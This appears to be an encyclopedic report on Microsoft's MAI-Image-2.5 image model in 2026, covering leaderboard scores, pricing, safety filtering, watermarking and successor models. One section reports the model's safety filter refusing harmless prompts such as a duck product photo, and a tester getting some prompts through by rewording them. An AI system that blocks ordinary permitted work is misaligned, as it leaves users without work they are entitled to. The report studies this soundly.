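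The choice of opponents also matters. Microsoft AI counted matches against all active models, and Arena's editing leaderboard had 47 models in late May. MAI-Image-2.5 should win 64% of its votes against the twelfth-ranked model, which had 1303 points. The overall scores account for the strength of each opponent, so they are a better guide to how the top models compare.

Microsoft AI claims strong results in "prompt adherence, visual quality, and controlled image modification". As with the text-to-image rankings, a single vote doesn't distinguish between these qualities. The chart would also be hard for outsiders to check against Arena's current tables, because on 30 July Arena switched its editing boards to the seven categories it uses for text-to-image.

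### What a picture cost

Microsoft charged by the token, with different rates for the prompt, any picture the user supplies, and the finished result:

| Price per million tokens | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text input | $5.00 | $1.75 |
| Image input | $8.00 | $1.75 |
| Image output | $47.00 | $19.50 |

The full model's output price was about 42% higher than the roughly $33 Microsoft had charged for MAI-Image-2. Flash had the same output price as MAI-Image-2-Efficient, Microsoft AI's earlier budget model, and added editing.

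To turn these rates into the price of a picture, a customer needs to know how many tokens a picture uses. Microsoft's June documentation doesn't include the number. In its Foundry catalog, Microsoft lists an output limit of 4,096 tokens, which would make a picture cost up to 19 cents, but several other sources point to 1,024. Maxim AI's *mai-image-2.5 Cost Calculator* gives 1,024 as the maximum on OpenRouter. Artificial Analysis puts the cost of 1,000 pictures at $48.10 for the full model and $20.00 for Flash, and both figures match 1,024 tokens per picture. One tester on OpenRouter also paid about 4.8 cents for each. The sums are:

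1,024 × $47 / 1,000,000 = $0.048

1,024 × $19.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.020

A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels therefore cost about 4.8 cents, or 2 cents with Flash. A 100-token prompt added only 0.05 cents. An edit cost more because the customer also paid for the original picture. If that also used 1,024 tokens, it added about 0.8 cents with the full model and 0.2 cents with Flash.

In one snapshot, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $7.60 per million input tokens. Text tokens cost $5 per million and image tokens $8, so unless discounts affected the average, images made up about 87% of the input tokens. Many of these customers were evidently using the model for editing, though a single app accounted for most of the traffic.

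The September list from Artificial Analysis gives a rough comparison of Microsoft's prices with its rivals'. Microsoft's own prices hadn't changed since June. The scores are for editing.

| Model | Cost of 1,000 pictures | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | $20.00 | 1089 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | $48.10 | 1113 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $67.00 | 1108 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, high quality | $133.00 | 1102 |
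| Nano Banana Pro | $134.00 | 1099 |
| GPT-Image-2, high quality | $211.00 | 1122 |

The price per token is a poor guide to the price per picture. In April, Microsoft charged $30 per million image output tokens for GPT-Image-2 on Foundry, compared with $47 for its own model. But GPT-Image-2 costs more per picture because it uses about seven times as many tokens. At $30 per million tokens, its cost of $211 for 1,000 pictures implies about 7,000 tokens per picture.

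That comparison somewhat favors Microsoft, because customers can choose a lower quality setting for GPT-Image-2. If a setting used fewer than about 1,600 tokens per picture, GPT-Image-2 would be the cheaper model. Arena tested GPT-Image-2 at "medium", so its Arena score does not correspond to the price of the "high" setting.

Microsoft AI claimed "market-leading quality per dollar" at Build. It based this on Arena scores and on public prices from May, converted to the cost of 1,000 pictures, and it compared only Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. It didn't say which quality setting it used for OpenAI's models. The claim still holds up quite well for editing. Among the models on Artificial Analysis's list that were available by June, none scored higher than Flash at the same price or less, and any that beat the full model cost several times as much. The advantage lasted only until July, when Muse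 Image came out and scored 1117 at $10 for 1,000 pictures, level with MAI-Image-2.5 for about a fifth of the price.

Flash looks like the better purchase for most customers. The full model costs 2.4 times as much and is 24 points ahead, enough to win about 53% of votes between the two. An advertising agency that will spend days on one picture can ignore the extra three cents. A retailer that needs 100,000 pictures would pay about $4,800 instead of $2,000 for a difference that many shoppers wouldn't notice.

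### Filters and red-team tests

Microsoft said it aimed to reduce harmful images, such as violent, gory or sexual ones, even when a user asks for them. As a first safeguard, it filtered unsafe images out of the training data. A model trained on few gory photographs is worse at producing new ones, but it can still combine harmless elements into a harmful image, so Microsoft also added filters around the finished model.

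One filter checks the prompt and can block the request before the model generates an image. Another checks the finished image before the user receives it. The second catches harmful images that result from harmless wording, including wording a user chose to get past the first. Under the preview terms, developers had to leave filtering and abuse monitoring on. In its documentation, Microsoft advised them to add safeguards suited to their own products.

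Filters that check only the prompt are poor at catching abusive edits, because the harm can depend on the picture. "Make her wear a swimsuit" might be harmless for a drawing but abusive for a photograph of a real classmate. The model's ability to preserve a face makes such misuse more convincing. Microsoft prohibits using the model to deceive people or impersonate real individuals, and it names depictions of public figures as a common risk. It describes its safeguards only as "prompt and output filtering", so it is unclear whether a filter also examines the uploaded picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, by contrast, describes checks on uploaded pictures and a combined analysis of picture and prompt to detect malicious edits.

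Before the release, Microsoft's red teams tested MAI-Image-2.5 the same way as MAI-Image-2, trying new attacks after the developers made fixes. Microsoft reported less about the results this time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026), for a more expensive version released in July, repeats the June wording almost exactly.

| Model card | Testing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Image-2, March | Eight categories of harm, before and after fixes | Significantly fewer problems, and those left generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce |
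| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.5, June | "Multiple" categories of harm, before and after fixes | None |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, July | The same as in June | None |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6, September | A range of attacks, including higher-severity content | "Broadly consistent with the prior model version" |

The March result was vague, since a significant decrease could mean from 200 problems to 100 or from 20 to two. The September result depends on a comparison with the previous version, but Microsoft had published no results for that version, so readers can't make the comparison. At the end of the June card, Microsoft promised an update once training was complete and evaluation data became available.

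The March results are weak evidence about the safety of MAI-Image-2.5, because editing was new and the model tested in March couldn't accept photographs. Microsoft may have found the same improvement in MAI-Image-2.5 and not reported it, so the new model wasn't necessarily less safe than its predecessor.

OpenAI's card shows that a company can publish more without giving attackers much help. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and counted the results. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product based on GPT-Image-2, about 75% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the filters blocked another 23%, and 1.64% produced a harmful picture that a user would have seen. For sexual content, the rate of such harmful pictures was 2.07%. OpenAI graded the pictures automatically and warned that some labels may be wrong. It published these figures in September, five months after the model's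 release. Microsoft gives no comparable figure for any of its image models in these cards.

### Marking pictures as AI-made

A picture can carry evidence of its origin in two main ways. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a record of where the picture came from to the file, but this record is easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it is more likely to survive. OpenAI uses both methods for ChatGPT Images 2.5, with Google DeepMind's SynthID as the watermark.

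Microsoft mentions neither method in the model card for MAI-Image-2.5. It came closest with a sentence in the Build keynote: "Voice models include protections against unauthorized cloning, and all outputs are watermarked." Here "all outputs" could mean those of all seven new models or only those of the voice models. The second reading is more natural because the sentence begins with voice models.

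In the Foundry documentation, Microsoft asked developers to disclose that a picture is AI-generated when they share or publish it. This works for honest companies but doesn't stop a user who wants to pass off an edited photograph as real, which is when a mark on the image would matter most.

### Harmless prompts that the filters refused

Filters also refuse some harmless requests. At Build, Microsoft AI said it had "reduced over-refusals" of this kind across its new models, but it gave no rate for any of them.

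The most detailed outside evidence on the safeguards is a small test by Nate's Image Model Arena, a comparison site separate from the Arena leaderboard. The tester sent a standard set of 40 prompts to MAI-Image-2.5 through OpenRouter. The model produced 30 pictures, and Azure's safety system blocked the other ten requests. The blocked prompts included a 1950s school dance, a 1980s roller disco, two advertisements with people eating burgers, and a product photograph with a duck as the model. The system blocked all five prompts in the fashion and glamour group.

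The tester then rewrote the prompts. The school dance and roller disco prompts worked with plainer wording. Another worked after the tester changed "pinup centerfold" to "tasteful vintage fashion magazine page". Two fashion prompts worked only after the tester replaced the person with a mannequin. The remaining five, including the duck and both burger advertisements, failed in every version.

Blocking a pinup centerfold might be reasonable. The block on the mannequins suggests that the filter was also reacting to people in fashion pictures more generally, perhaps as a precaution against sexual content, but that doesn't explain why it blocked the duck. The error messages cited a content safety violation with little further explanation, so a customer could only guess which words to change.

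Ten refusals out of 40 is a rate of 25%, but that isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary use. The prompts weren't a random sample of harmless requests, and half of the refusals came from one theme, so a clothing brand might see refusals every day and a furniture shop none. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. The filter settings may also have differed between OpenRouter and a customer's own Foundry account.

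The tester called the model "a hard do-not-use" for people working alone, partly because of the pictures that weren't blocked. In two of them, a computer faced away from the people using it. That verdict is harsher than the Arena votes suggest, but Arena's scores come from choices between finished pictures, so they don't account for blocked requests. The site's page on the model doesn't include a response from Microsoft.

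A stricter filter usually stops more harmful pictures and more harmless ones, so the refusals might have been a side effect of better protection. Microsoft published neither rate, so customers can't judge the tradeoff. OpenAI's test used prompts meant to cause trouble and didn't measure how often its filters refuse harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a school dance.

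## June to December 2026: use in Microsoft products and replacement by newer models

MAI-Image-2.5 was already running in PowerPoint when Microsoft AI released it to developers on 2 June 2026, and was beginning to be added to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. By 23 July it was also in Bing Image Creator, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. Newer models were overtaking it on the leaderboards by then, and Microsoft AI announced its successor in August.

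### PowerPoint, OneDrive and Bing

Bing Image Creator made the most complete switch to Microsoft's own models. Microsoft AI described it as "100% in-house by default", with MAI-Image-2.5 handling both new pictures and edits. Eight months earlier, two of the three models it offered were OpenAI's. Microsoft AI didn't say whether other models remained available as options.

PowerPoint used MAI-Image-2.5 for image-to-image tasks, which start from an existing picture. Microsoft AI didn't specify which model PowerPoint used to make pictures from text. In OneDrive, MAI-Image-2.5 was the default for "key" editing tasks, which Microsoft AI didn't list.

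It is unclear whether the model reached Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft AI had started adding MAI-Image-2 to Copilot in March, so an upgrade would have been a natural step. But the only Copilot product in the July post is Dragon Copilot, a tool for doctors that uses one of Microsoft's speech recognition models.

Microsoft AI published four figures about the change:

| Product | Reported result | Compared with |
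|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | GPU costs up to 84% lower | GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive | Save rate 26% higher | Not stated |
| OneDrive | P95 latency about 25% lower | Not stated |
| OneDrive | 2.5 times the efficiency, at medium load | Not stated |

An 84% saving in GPUs, the chips that run these models, would let the same chips handle about six times as many edits. Microsoft AI said "up to", so this is the best case, and it gave no average. It also didn't say which quality setting it used for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which is much more expensive to run at "high" than at lower settings. On Artificial Analysis's price list, a picture from MAI-Image-2.5 cost about 77% less than one from GPT-Image-2 at "high". A saving of around 80% is therefore believable if PowerPoint would otherwise have used "high", but doubtful for a lower setting.

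The saving goes to Microsoft, not to the person making slides. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032, so the company can pick whichever model suits each feature. Its choice of MAI-Image-2.5 shows that the model was good enough for the cost, but not necessarily that it made the best pictures.

P95 latency is the waiting time that 95% of requests stay within. Companies track it because a small group of very slow requests can be hard to notice in an average. It doesn't measure how long a typical user waited. Microsoft AI didn't give the number of seconds before or after the change, but if P95 latency in OneDrive was 20 seconds before, a 25% cut would bring it to 15 seconds.

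The save rate, presumably the share of edited pictures that users keep, is the most interesting of the four figures because it comes from people using the model on their own photographs. Microsoft AI probably means a relative increase, for example from 20% to about 25%, but it didn't give either rate. It also didn't name the model that MAI-Image-2.5 replaced in OneDrive, which matters because beating GPT-Image-2 would be a much better result than beating an older model.

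The design of the comparison is probably a bigger concern than the sample size. If there were only 200 edits before the change and 200 after, a rise from 20% to 25% could easily be chance, but a service as large as OneDrive should produce far more edits than that. To compare the models properly, Microsoft would assign users at random to the old or the new one during the same weeks. Microsoft AI wrote only that the rate had increased "since rollout", which could describe a before-and-after comparison. In that case, a redesigned button or a wave of holiday photos could account for some of the rise. Shorter waits could too, because fewer people would give up before seeing the result.

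### MAI-Image-2.5-Pro

On 23 July, Microsoft AI released MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, a version for detailed edits, precise lettering and "hero imagery", the large main picture of an advertisement or web page. Its input prices were the same as the standard model's, but its image output cost $106 per million tokens, compared with $47. At 1,024 tokens per picture, the output price comes to about $108.50 per 1,000 pictures, which matches the price listed by Artificial Analysis.

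Microsoft AI reported that Pro has 20 billion parameters and a limit of about one megapixel, the same as the standard model. It didn't explain what made Pro better. Pro may be a later snapshot from the same training run, since its model card gives the same start date, 17 April. It may also take more steps per picture, which would help explain why Microsoft charges more than twice as much per token.

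On 19 August, Artificial Analysis ranked Pro first for editing and seventh for text-to-image, in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026). Six days later, Artificial Analysis gave first place to a preview of MAI-Image-2.6.

Pro was poor value for customers who only wanted to make new pictures. It cost more than twice as much as the standard model, but the two were effectively tied in the late September table from Artificial Analysis, with 1099 ± 8 points for Pro and 1103 ± 8 for the standard model. The only outside opinion in the launch post came from Rob Reilly, the chief creative officer of WPP, who called Pro's accuracy with text "a real breakthrough". WPP had been a customer for Microsoft's image models since March.

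### A lower rank with the same score

MAI-Image-2.5 dropped ten places on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard between May and October, but its score barely moved:

| Date in 2026 | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 1254 | 3rd |
| 5 June | 1253 | 4th |
| 10 August | about 1257 | about 9th or 10th (estimate) |
| 26 October | 1253 | 13th of 82 |

The October figures come from Arena's public dataset via LLMReference, an online catalog of AI models. By then MAI-Image-2.5 had 61,286 votes, about six times as many as in early June, and the interval for its score ran from 1249 to 1257. These votes are much stronger evidence than the early June ones that the launch score was not due to chance.

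MAI-Image-2.6 launched in August with 1,336 points, 79 more than MAI-Image-2.5, which puts the older model's score at 1,257. Its August rank is less certain. Twelve models were ahead of it on 26 October, and Arena had added six text-to-image models since 10 August. Two of these, Recraft V4.1 Flash and Qwen-Image-2.1, scored far below MAI-Image-2.5 on Artificial Analysis and probably did on Arena as well. The other four were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and a variant of xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0. MAI-Image-2.5 was ninth in August if all four entered above it, or tenth if only three did.

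The identities of five of the models ahead of MAI-Image-2.5 in August are fairly certain. GPT-Image-2, Reve 2.0 and Nano Banana 2 had already been ahead in June. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 joined the leaderboard on 7 August and had 1,316 points three days later, and MAI-Image-2.6 joined on 10 August. The others were probably among four models that Arena added between 7 July and 4 August: Meta's Muse Image, Reve 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. A model that had been just behind in June, such as Nano Banana Pro, could also have overtaken it.

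MAI-Image-2.5 also fell in Arena's image-editing ranking. It entered in second place with 1403 points, was fifth by mid-August, and was ninth of 59 on 6 October with 1401 points from 190,081 votes. Its score had barely changed, but more models now scored above it.

### Why GPT-Image-2's score fell

GPT-Image-2 entered Arena's text-to-image board with 1,512 points in April and had about 1,381 in August. A difference in quality settings probably does not explain the drop, because the August entry is labelled "medium" and Arena's log shows the same label on 21 April, the day the model joined.

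The pool of voters changed instead. The first score came from a narrower group, which Arena didn't describe, and the 5 May update included votes from Arena's full user base. By 3 June the score was 1384, so nearly all of the fall happened within six weeks of the launch.

Nano Banana 2 had about 1,270 points in April and 1,269 in June, so a shift in the whole scale can't explain the change. The gap between the two models narrowed by 127 points, which is too much for random error, since margins on Arena are usually around 10 points or less. Arena also started counting votes from converted chat sessions on 12 May, but it expected those to shift scores only slightly.

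The first score made OpenAI's lead among ordinary users look much larger than it was. At that score, MAI-Image-2.5 would win about 18% of votes against a model with 1,512 points, compared with 32% at its June score. Comparing the April score with one from August would also overstate how much Microsoft caught up by 131 points.

### MAI-Image-2.6

Microsoft AI announced MAI-Image-2.6 on 10 August, when it ranked second on Arena's text-to-image board. It scored 79 points higher than MAI-Image-2.5, which means voters should prefer its pictures about 61% of the time. Microsoft AI reported gains in every category. In text rendering, the lead was 91 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 63%.

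According to Arena's post, copied by TraeAI, the new model was 45 points behind GPT-Image-2 and should win about 44% of votes against it. MAI-Image-2.5 had been 130 points behind in early June, so Microsoft had closed about two-thirds of the gap in ten weeks.

Microsoft AI's claim that the result "firmly establishes" its models ahead of those from Meta, Google and xAI was too strong. Its lead over xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was only 20 points, enough to win 53% of votes between the two, and Grok had been on the leaderboard for three days. By late September, Artificial Analysis had Grok 5 points ahead of MAI-Image-2.6, a tie given the margins of error.

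Both models have 20 billion parameters, so the improvement did not come from a larger model. Their dates suggest that both came from one training run. If so, nearly two more months of training probably produced much of the gain, along with any changes Microsoft made during that time.

Microsoft also raised the size limit to 2,359,296 pixels (1536 by 1536), 2.25 times the previous limit. A square picture of that size is about 13 centimeters wide when printed at 300 dots per inch, the usual resolution for good printing. Nano Banana 2 could already make pictures with seven times as many pixels.

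Developers got the model on Foundry on 4 September, together with a cheaper version, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) lists two further additions. Users can combine several reference pictures, for example to put a person from one photograph beside a product from another. The model can also search the web before it draws, which should help with prompts about recent events or unfamiliar buildings.

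MAI-Image-2.6 scored only slightly higher than its predecessor on Arena's editing leaderboard. It entered in third place on 18 August with 1,420 points, 19 more than MAI-Image-2.5 and 43 fewer than GPT-Image-2, and had risen to second by 4 September. Artificial Analysis ranked it first for editing and second for text-to-image on 25 August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026). The higher editing rank is surprising because Artificial Analysis tests GPT-Image-2 at "high" and Arena tests it at "medium", which should have made GPT-Image-2 harder to beat on Artificial Analysis. The different prompts and voters probably had a larger effect than the setting.

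24/7 Wall St. called the ranking "hard evidence" that Microsoft's plan to replace outside models in its own products was working. The switch in Bing Image Creator is much better evidence, since a leaderboard can't show whether the plan was working.

The late September table from Artificial Analysis shows how quickly MAI-Image-2.5 had become poor value for making new pictures:

| Model | Text-to-image score | Cost of 1,000 pictures |
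|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, max quality | 1195 ± 9 | $210.70 |
| GPT-Image-2, high quality | 1171 ± 9 | $211.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1148 ± 10 | $38.90 |
| Muse Image | 1112 ± 10 | $10.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 1105 ± 9 | $19.50 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1103 ± 8 | $48.10 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 1099 ± 8 | $108.50 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | 1033 ± 9 | $20.00 |

MAI-Image-2.6 was better than MAI-Image-2.5 and 19% cheaper. MAI-Image-2.6-Flash matched the older model for about 40% of its price. After 4 September, developers had little reason to use any version of MAI-Image-2.5 for new pictures, unless they wanted to keep a finished product unchanged.

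Microsoft AI claimed "the best price-per-Elo performance in the world" for MAI-Image-2.6. Dividing a price by an Elo score doesn't mean much, because only differences between scores are meaningful. Even by that measure, Meta's Muse Image does better in this table, since it costs about a quarter as much as MAI-Image-2.6 and scores only 36 points less. Microsoft AI may have used other scores or a shorter list of competitors.

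It also reported that MAI-Image-2.6-Flash was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-Image-2 at "medium", with "72% greater efficiency". Taken literally, that means 1.72 times as many pictures per chip, or 42% less chip time for each. The July figure for PowerPoint implied about six times as many edits per chip, from a model that Microsoft hadn't designed for speed. PowerPoint's comparison may have used GPT-Image-2 at a higher setting, or Microsoft AI may have meant a 72% lower cost. In either case, "up to 84%" looks like a best case that other products may not reach.

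### MAI-Image-2.7 and OpenAI's autumn releases

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 joined Arena on 8 September, four days after MAI-Image-2.6 reached Foundry. Its two versions, Sunburst and Flare, took the top two places for text-to-image on Artificial Analysis. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 also joined that leaderboard, and by the end of September MAI-Image-2.6 had fallen from second place to fifth.

Microsoft AI released a preview of MAI-Image-2.7 on 27 October that could only edit pictures. It ranked second on Artificial Analysis's editing leaderboard with 1,193 points, behind GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft claimed improvements over MAI-Image-2.6 in all ten uses and all seven types of edit that Artificial Analysis tests. It also claimed the best results of any model in four areas: restoring pictures, edits that need reasoning, changes of scene or style, and text and symbols. Its largest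 lead over the next-best model was 24 points, in scenes and styles, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between the two.

OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.6 eight days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the model generates pictures 50% faster than before, and its Flare version can finish one in as little as six seconds at low quality. OpenAI reported that people were making 4 billion images a week with its products. Microsoft AI's July post mentioned "millions of users" but gave no count of pictures, so use of the two companies' products can't be compared.

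The full version of MAI-Image-2.7, one of the models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), followed on 17 November at Microsoft's Ignite conference. A Chinese news report, *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场* (杨, 2026), gave its price as about $35 for 1,000 pictures, and that of a new Flash version as about $10. Microsoft was now selling its best image model for about a quarter less than it had charged for MAI-Image-2.5 in June.

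As of 16 November, MAI-Image-2.7 ranked first for editing on Artificial Analysis with 1,215 points, 4 more than GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at its "max" setting. A 4-point lead means winning about 50.6% of votes, so the two models were level in quality, but Microsoft's model cost about a fifth as much. Microsoft cautioned that such comparisons depend on the settings, the task and the method of evaluation.

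The improvement over Microsoft's previous model, MAI-Image-2.6, was clearer. Microsoft AI reported a gain of 65 points for editing, enough to win about 59% of votes between the two models.

Both versions of MAI-Image-2.7 can make pictures with transparent backgrounds, so designers don't have to cut out logos and product photographs by hand. Microsoft AI also opened Canvas, a workspace where users can start from a sketch, select part of a picture and change only that part. Developers using MAI-Image-2.5 had to describe in words the area they wanted to change.

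### The ranking going into December 2026

Microsoft entered December with the top-ranked editing model on Artificial Analysis, by a margin too small to matter. The latest figures for the other boards are older:

| Leaderboard | Microsoft's best model | MAI-Image-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, editing | 1st on 16 November (MAI-Image-2.7) | 7th in late September |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-image | 5th in late September (MAI-Image-2.6) | 10th in late September |
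| Arena, editing | 2nd on 4 September (MAI-Image-2.6) | 9th on 6 October |
| Arena, text-to-image | 2nd on 4 September (MAI-Image-2.6) | 13th on 26 October |

Most of these ranks have probably changed. Arena had added MAI-Image-2.7 to its text-to-image board by 29 November, and any version of GPT-Image-2.6 on the board would probably also rank above MAI-Image-2.5. MAI-Image-2.5 is therefore probably 14th or lower in December. Microsoft's best text-to-image rank is harder to guess, because Arena's September figures predate MAI-Image-2.7 and two generations of OpenAI's models.

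### Was MAI-Image-2.5 retired?

LLMReference lists MAI-Image-2.5 as retired on 1 October 2026 and marks its Foundry version as deprecated. If that is right, developers could use the model for only four months.

The date is plausible but unconfirmed. LLMReference gives no source for it and still labels the model "Preview" in the same entry. Microsoft's own catalog listed the model as a preview in late September, without a retirement date. The retirement schedule Microsoft published in June didn't include any of its own image models. Arena still ranked MAI-Image-2.5 on 26 October, but a leaderboard can keep a model's score after the developer withdraws the model.

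The June schedule did include OpenAI's image models. Microsoft planned to offer GPT-Image-2 until 21 April 2027, a year after its release. Companies that needed the same model to keep working for a year could plan around a published date if they used OpenAI's, but not if they used Microsoft's.
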